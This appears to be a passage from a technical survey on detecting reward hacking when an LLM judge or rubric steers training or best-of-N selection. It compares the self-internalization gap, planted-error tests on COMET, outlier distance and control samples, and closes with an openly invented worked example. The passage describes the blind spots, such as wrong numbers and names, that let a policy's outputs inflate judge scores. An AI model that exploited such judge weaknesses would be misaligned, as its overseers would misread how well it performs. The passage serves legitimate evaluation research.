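The exploitation rate used in rubric training requires three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. To avoid this grading, Mahmoud and colleagues devised the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how much the policy's usual writing differs from what it writes when it can read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The evaluator then calculates how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it. The gap is

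Δ = average of [ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, C)],

where x is the prompt, C its rubric, o a response and ℓ the average log-probability per token. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, Δ rises towards zero. If Δ stops rising, training has probably stopped teaching the policy anything the rubric describes.

Within each of the four main training runs, Δ and the reference panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, including runs where the weak judge's own scores gave no reason to stop.

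The result held for larger policies trained on medical questions with the weak judge. Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps apart for the one with 32 billion. Stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the peak of the training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. Choosing the wrong checkpoint therefore lowered the panel score only slightly in these runs.

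Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for a rise in Δ. One was that the responses written with the rubric were getting worse, but the panel's scores for those responses stayed high throughout. The other was that answers were simply getting longer, but answers grew most under the weak judge, and Δ stalled in those runs.

Δ can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept rising to the end, even though panel models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers on most questions.

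Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose another measure that needs no labels. It estimates how much reusable structure a model of limited size can still learn from the data a loop generates. This could show that self-play has stalled, but a high value wouldn't show that the data are right, because consistent mistakes are also easy to learn.

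Output length is the easiest signal to monitor but a poor way to detect the loop. In Zhou's experiments, the Gemma runs with inflated scores hit the length limit far more often than before, but the new false positives from his Qwen policy were shorter than the old ones. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens without any hacking, and it grew almost as much when the answer key supplied the reward.

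### With only the judge

Before a judge steers anything, developers can test it by planting errors in good outputs and measuring how far the score falls. They can also let the judge choose among many candidates and then read what it chose. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did both with COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

In one study, researchers drew 100 translations of each sentence from a small German–English model and used COMET to choose one by MBR. When they read the chosen translations, they noticed wrong numbers and misspelled names. One said a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. They then counted genuine number errors across the test set in both translation directions. The error rate was 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, a version of chrF, compared with 7.2% for one version of COMET and 16.6% for another.

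Selection is a good way to find what the judge overrates, because those features become more common among the selected outputs. The flaw in the earlier example occurs in 1% of outputs and always wins. A person who reads 50 random outputs will probably see it once or not at all, but 50 winners of best-of-16 will include about seven outputs with the flaw.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by changing one detail at a time in human translations and comparing COMET scores before and after.

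| Change | Average fall in COMET score |
|---|---|
| Error in a number | 0.037 |
| Error in a name | 0.068 |
| Error in an ordinary noun | 0.232 |
| Unrelated sentence, German to English | 1.277 |
| Unrelated sentence, English to German | 1.560 |

The COMET scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, about three times the penalty for a wrong number. A translation with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one because of its wording. An earlier test missed this because it compared each correct translation with a copy that differed only in its numbers, and COMET mostly scored the correct one higher. A planted-error test should therefore check whether the score falls and whether the drop is large enough to outweigh ordinary differences between outputs.

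The blind spot was hard to remove even after it was found. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 planted errors added to 640,000 ordinary examples. With the heaviest penalty they tried, the new version lowered scores more for several kinds of number and name errors than for noun errors, but it was still not sensitive enough to a single changed digit. When used to choose translations, it still did worse on numbers and names than BLEU and chrF++ in most comparisons.

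The study covers one language pair and an old metric, so its figures don't describe current judges, but its method applies to any judge. Planted errors can test only for weaknesses someone has thought of, while reading the judge's choices can reveal others if the reader recognizes them. Zhou's anchoring test also tests the judge, but it requires questions with known answers.

### Uncertainty and unusual outputs

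A judge could also output a measure of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to return an interval with each score. The interval should widen as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, and the method accounts for this width when it updates the policy. An evaluator could also track the average width and investigate any increase.

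Intervals of this kind usually come with a guarantee about how often they contain the true value, but the guarantee assumes that new outputs resemble those used to set the intervals, and steering undermines that assumption. Uncertainty also can't reveal errors the judge makes with high confidence. Before calibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave some programs a probability above 0.9 of being correct, but only 74% of those were correct. The judge read the programs without running them, so it had no test results to reveal the errors it missed.

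*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for unusual outputs inside the reward model instead. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. The method records the average μ and covariance Σ of these lists for responses written before reinforcement learning. It then measures how far a new response s lies from them, using the Mahalanobis distance:

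D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response lies from the average. If one number describes each response, this is the distance in standard deviations, and if there are several, it also accounts for how they normally vary together. The share of responses that lie unusually far from the average is a measure of reward hacking.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked were much more extreme outliers than other responses. But the labels were based on crude symptoms such as repetition, excessive caution and answers that missed the point. A tidy solution with one arithmetic error might not stand out. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so developers can't apply this test to a judge they already have.

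The study also uses the distance as a penalty during training, then cites the smaller number of outliers as evidence that the penalty works. That evidence is circular, because training pushed the policy to avoid outliers whether or not its answers improved. The study's GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence, although GPT-4 is also a learned judge.

### What a random control sample adds

A control sample consists of outputs that the judge did not influence. For best-of-N, it is one candidate drawn at random from each set. For training, it is a set of responses from the starting policy. Saving a few hundred of these outputs takes almost no effort, but a team that discards the losing candidates or the original weights can't collect a control sample later.

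An evaluator can use a control sample to separate the judge's usual leniency from the inflation that steering adds. In Zhou's programming test, unselected programs already had a gap of 0.20, so selection accounted for only 0.39 of the final 0.59.

Control outputs also reveal changes in the judge. If the judge scores the same saved responses every month and their average score rises, the judge caused the rise, not the policy. The judge may have been retrained or updated by its provider, or someone may have made a small edit to its prompt. When Zhou rescored the same programs, Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one.

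For tasks without exact answers, people can compare steered and control outputs without knowing which is which. The control sample can also supply the unsteered data that MINTADJUST and the outlier test need.

A training run needs another kind of control, because training can improve a model even when its reward is uninformative. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated their training with random rewards. Accuracy rose by 0.65 points, within the margin of error, compared with 4.65 points with the judge's rewards. The judge's verdicts must therefore have produced most of the improvement.

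### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden audit | True answers for a few hundred items | False acceptances of any kind, if common enough | Rare errors; qualities the answers don't cover | Labeling, and new items after repeated use |
| MINTADJUST | Other metrics and unsteered outputs | Inflation specific to the steering metric | Errors that the metrics share | Low |
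| Self-internalization gap | The policy's probabilities and a rubric | Training that no longer teaches what the rubric describes | Faults in the rubric | 3,000 responses per checkpoint |
| Planted errors | The judge and some good outputs | Weaknesses that someone thought to test | Unexpected weaknesses | Low |
| Decoding as a probe | The judge, a policy and attentive readers | Blind spots that the policy can trigger | Flaws that readers overlook | Many candidates per prompt, and reading time |
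| Judge's uncertainty | A judge that reports it | Unfamiliar outputs | Confident errors | Special training or calibration |
| Outlier distance | A specially trained reward model | Obvious degeneration, such as repetition | Errors in ordinary-looking outputs | Training the reward model |
| Control sample | Outputs saved before steering | Changes in the judge | Errors in steered outputs, unless someone checks them | Very low |

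Suppose a team trains a model to answer science questions with numerical answers. A frozen judge with a short rubric supplies the reward, and the team keeps two sets of 500 questions with known answers. All figures in this example are invented.

Before training, the team takes 40 correct solutions and changes one number in the final sum of each. The judge accepts 14 of the altered solutions, so the team expects wrong sums to become a problem. The team then uses the first set of questions to monitor the training run.

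| Invented measurement | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 72% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Judge–truth gap | 10 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Pass rate predicted from other judges | 60% | 70% | 77% |
| Self-internalization gap | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Share of outliers | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Judge's pass rate on saved step 0 answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |

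Between steps 200 and 400, the pass rate rises by 13 points while accuracy stays about the same, so the judge–truth gap doubles. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin on each measurement is about ±4 points. The judge still passes 60% of the saved answers, so it hasn't changed.

The other judges predict a pass rate of 77% at step 400, which indicates an excess of 8 points. This is less than half of the 18 points by which the gap has grown since the start, because the other judges also accept many of the new errors. The self-internalization gap is no longer improving, which also suggests that the team should have stopped earlier. The outlier test finds nothing because the wrong answers are tidy and look normal.

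The team chooses the checkpoint from step 200 and opens the second set of questions. The starting model gets 49% right and the chosen one 56%. The team should publish 56%, since the 58% comes from questions that helped choose the checkpoint. The 7-point gain has a margin of error of about ±6 points if we treat the two results as independent. The model has probably improved, but the team can't say by how much.
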